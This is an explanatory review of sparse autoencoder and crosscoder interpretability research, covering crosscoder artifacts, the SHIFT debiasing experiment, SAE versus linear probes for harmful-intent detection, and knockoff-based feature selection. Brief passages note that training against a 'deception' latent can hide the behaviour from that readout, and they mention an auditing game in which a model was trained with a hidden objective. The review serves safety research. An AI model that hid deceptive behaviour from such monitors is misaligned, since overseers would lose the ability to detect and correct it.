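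Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways in which an L1 penalty can produce such latents for features that both models share. The penalty for latent j is proportional to

$$f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big),$$

where f_j is its activation and the two d's are the directions it writes.

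The first is complete shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty shrinks a short direction to zero. If a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty subtracts up to 0.2 from each, the crosscoder records 0.8 and 0. The base model still has the feature, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

The second, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents the feature in the base model with different latents. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together also have a total penalty of 2, so L1 doesn't favor the shared one. A top-k rule favors the shared latent because the separate latents use two of the k places. The rule also puts no direct penalty on length, which reduces shrinkage.

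To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only latent and calculate how much of it would best explain the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They detect shrinkage by applying the same calculation to the base model's reconstruction error, and decoupling by applying it to the reconstruction.

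They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with two crosscoders that had about 100 active latents per token. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them failed these tests. Most of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They included latents for false statements by the user and for several kinds of request that the chat model refuses.

The researchers also tested whether these latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own predictions this closed. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model, judging by the lengths of their directions, and split them in half. Near the start of a response, the half that looked more specific closed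 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more specific did no better than the other, and sometimes did worse.

The L1 crosscoder still had the relevant information. With all their latents, both crosscoders closed 78 percent of the gap near the start of a response and 59 percent over full responses. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by their new test instead of by length, the top half did almost as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents. The penalty had mainly made length a poor guide to which latents were new.

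Even with BatchTopK, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the latents did over full responses. A crosscoder also cannot show whether chat training created a feature or changed when the model uses one it already had.

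## Finding and removing an unwanted dependence with sparse features

If sparse features show what a model relies on, people should be able to use them to find and remove an unwanted dependence. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this on a classifier that judged people's professions largely by their gender. The sparsity penalty applied only to SAEs that described an already trained language model, but the researchers used those SAEs to change the classifier itself.

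### A classifier that relies on gender

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this set, so a classifier can do equally well by learning either. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, where gender does not predict profession.

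The classifier is a logistic regression on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over each biography. On the balanced test set, it got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time. Its answer matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

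$$\frac{a+b}{2}=0.619, \qquad \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=0.874,$$

which gives a = 0.993 and b = 0.245. The classifier was almost always right about people who fit the pattern in its training data, and wrong about three quarters of those who did not. If it had ignored gender, a and b would be about equal and its answers would match gender about half the time.

### How SHIFT edits the classifier

The editing method, SHIFT, begins by looking for the latents that most affect the classifier's loss on the biased training data. Marks and colleagues had trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual activations of every layer. Ablating all of these latents one at a time would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If m is the loss and a latent has activation a, setting it to zero changes the loss by roughly

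$$m(0)-m(a)\approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The formula is inaccurate when the slope changes between zero and a. If m = a², the slope at a = 2 is 4, so the formula predicts a fall of 4 × 2 = 8, but m falls by only 4. The researchers therefore averaged the slope over ten points between zero and a, which predicts a fall of 3.6 in this example.

The search found 67 influential latents. The researchers read the texts that activated each one most strongly and looked at which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession and set them to zero, including one that was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept one that was active on "RN" and "nurse". As an optional last step, they retrained the logistic regression on the same biased data, using activations from the edited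 model.

| Classifier on Pythia-70M | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

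With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used labels that separate gender from profession. The concept bottleneck, which didn't use such labels either, described each biography only by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "dissertation", yet its answers still matched gender 60.1 percent of the time. The similarity scores may have leaked information about gender, as concept scores in earlier bottleneck models leaked other information.

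The comparison with neurons supports the claim that the SAEs made the model easier to edit. Marks and colleagues had to abandon a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers, gave the most influential latents an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100 and the most influential neurons 36.0. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate, accuracy rose only to 75.5 percent. Choosing 55 latents the same way gave 88.5 percent, the same accuracy as when people chose latents by interpreting them.

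They repeated the experiment on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Ablating 43 of 46 latents reduced the match with gender from 81.9 to 51.5 percent but also did some damage, since accuracy in the worst group was only 50.0 percent. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9 percent and overall accuracy to 95.0 percent. Ablating the same number of random latents changed almost nothing in either model, so the improvement depended on which latents people chose.

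### Whether the reliance on gender ended

The gap between a and b measures how much the classifier still favours people who fit the biased pattern. By this measure, little of the reliance remained in Pythia. The gap fell from 75 percentage points to 8 after the ablations and to 4 after retraining. The classifier trained on balanced data had a gap of about 1 point in the other direction.

The retraining result is better evidence than the ablation result. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the retraining data, so the regression could have relied on it again if the edited activations had contained an easily usable trace of gender. In Pythia the gap shrank, and in Gemma it grew only from 3 to about 5 points. However, Marks and colleagues retrained only the final regression. Training the whole language model on the biased data would have given it more ways to rebuild the gender signal.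 Training a model against an internal readout, such as the activation of a "deception" latent, can move the behaviour to where the readout doesn't detect it, without ending it.

Some information about gender could also have remained in the SAEs' reconstruction error, which made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance. SHIFT leaves this error in the classifier, and a person cannot interpret it to decide whether to remove it. In the paper's separate experiments on grammar, removing the error from the residual activations severely disrupted the model, so the error can contain information the model needs.

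An online critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, gives a better idea of how gender information passed through the model. Of the 55 ablated latents, 10 belonged to the SAE for the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer. Ablating only those 10 gave an accuracy of 85.6 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 percent, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84 percent and 58.5 percent. Much of the gender information therefore came directly from particular words, and ablating only the 45 latents in later layers did not remove all of it.

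The embedding SAE had only about three active latents per token, so ablating ten of them is much like deleting words, which works at least as well. The critique describes a probe trained on the biased biographies after pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" were removed. Without an SAE, it reached 93.7 percent accuracy and 89.2 percent worst-group accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. This probe used activations from layer 1. At layer 4, which the SHIFT experiment used, accuracy was 86.5 percent. Later layers may encode gender based on clues left in the text, such as first names, but the critique does not test this.

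*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which matched SHIFT's accuracy on three language models while using fewer latents and much less computing time. But its debiasing test uses the same biographies as SHIFT's, so it cannot show that either method works when the unwanted feature is harder to find in the text.

In an online discussion, Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and said this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thinks the approach could help when developers know about an unwanted dependence but have no data that separates it from the intended one. For example, a model that tells people what it believes is true may be hard to distinguish from one that tells them what they already believe. Deleting a list of words would not remove that difference. Another participant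 doubted that the problem would come up often, because developers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

### Detecting a concept that is already known

Besides editing a classifier, researchers can use sparse features to detect something specific, such as a harmful request, and can compare SAEs directly with an ordinary probe on that task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether a sentence was grammatical. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

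For each task, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on up to 128 of them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the model's activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

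Someone who tries enough SAEs will find one that happens to beat the alternatives on the test data. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task using separate validation data, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. For training data with some labels flipped at random, they instead compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

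These probes read only the last token of each text. An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Using the same method, SAE probes won on 19.6 percent of the tasks, up from 2.2 percent. But when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through learned attention weights, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative" than those in Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier post.

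A sensible label can describe a latent's behavior on one set of examples and still fail to predict it on another. One latent seemed to represent the phrase "living room" and detected it in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in a task closer to practical safety work. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key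 words in a harmful text.

A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training distribution and 0.999 on the new one. SAE probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Those with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on requests from the new distribution. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe.

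Reconstruction error was part of the problem. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on new ones. On the new requests, the probe wrongly ranked about 49 in 1,000 random pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, up from about 1 in 1,000. The reconstruction therefore lost information that mattered mainly for new requests.

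After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team reduced its work on improving SAEs. In *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, the interpretability company Goodfire argues that such comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data close to the training data. This criticism only partly applies to the two studies above, since Kantamneni and colleagues tested both noisy labels and shifted data, and the DeepMind team designed its test around a shift. The noisy labels were randomly flipped, though, so they may differ from the systematic errors in real data.

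### Discovering something unexpected

Detection may also be the wrong test of SAEs. A linear probe learns from labels which direction best separates the two classes, while an SAE learns its latents without labels for any task. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, so the experiments test the value of using few concepts more than they test SAEs. He considers it a fairer test to have people choose the latents, as in SHIFT. A member of the DeepMind team replied that good latents should at least have performed nearly as well as the linear probe, but agreed that most of the interesting applications of SAEs involve discovery.

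Another participant suggested that an SAE might find the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the benchmark's labels. A latent for that concept would be worse at predicting the labels but might be better at predicting whether the model refuses a request. Refusals would also be a better test of feature reliance than the labels.

The DeepMind team did make one useful discovery with its SAEs. In an early version of its data, a latent that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because all the questions were in the harmless set. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. The SAEs therefore probably contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

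Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset used to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that responded mainly to full stops had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But they later found the same problem without an SAE, when they ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that punctuation activated it most.

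They also used both methods to find wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Of the 1,000 labels checked, 25 percent were wrong according to the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels.

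SAEs may still be more convenient for this kind of search. Public collections of latents come with descriptions, and a set of latents can separate cues that a single linear probe would mix together. However, the descriptions need checking. One latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

In Anthropic's auditing game, teams also looked for an unknown problem, in this case a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a language model. Marks, who worked on the game, says that semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. He concludes that training data are easier to understand without interpretability methods than he and his colleagues had realised. An auditor's success with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the SAE was needed, unless auditors with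 a good search tool fail at the same task.

Marks attributes only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated. Even in the SHIFT experiment, he is not sure that the SAEs helped discover the reliance on gender. He was impressed that people who knew about the reliance could remove it without data that separated gender from profession.

### Deciding which latents carry real signal

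A search through thousands of latents will also turn up some that match the feature of interest by chance. If a researcher tests 32,000 unrelated latents and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive on each, about 1,600 will seem relevant. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries.

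The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every latent. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the procedure creates them without using the labels. Enkhbayar then fits an L1-penalised logistic regression to the originals and copies together and calculates

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where β_j is the coefficient of latent j and β̃_j that of its copy. If a latent adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label, it is no more likely than its copy to get the larger coefficient, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. The method selects latents with W_j of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

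$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

Enkhbayar set q to 0.1 and applied the method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled as positive or negative. He took the 512 latents with the highest average activation from a 32,768-latent SAE on one layer of Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 of them, or 25.2 percent, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula allows at most 11 latents to have values of −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is 0.093 and 13/129 is just over 0.1.

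He concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so an unselected latent may still be relevant. If two latents carry nearly the same information, neither adds much once the other is included, and the method may reject both. The L1 penalty can also select one of them arbitrarily, as in the lasso.

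The 10 percent limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so this particular list of 129 could exceed it. The limit is also guaranteed only if the copies behave like real latents. SAE latents are exactly zero on most inputs, but Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which almost never produces exact zeros.

Enkhbayar acknowledges that even a correct selection would show only that a latent is associated with sentiment. It would not show that the model relies on that latent. Starting with the most active latents also excludes more than 98 percent of the SAE, including most latents for rare features.
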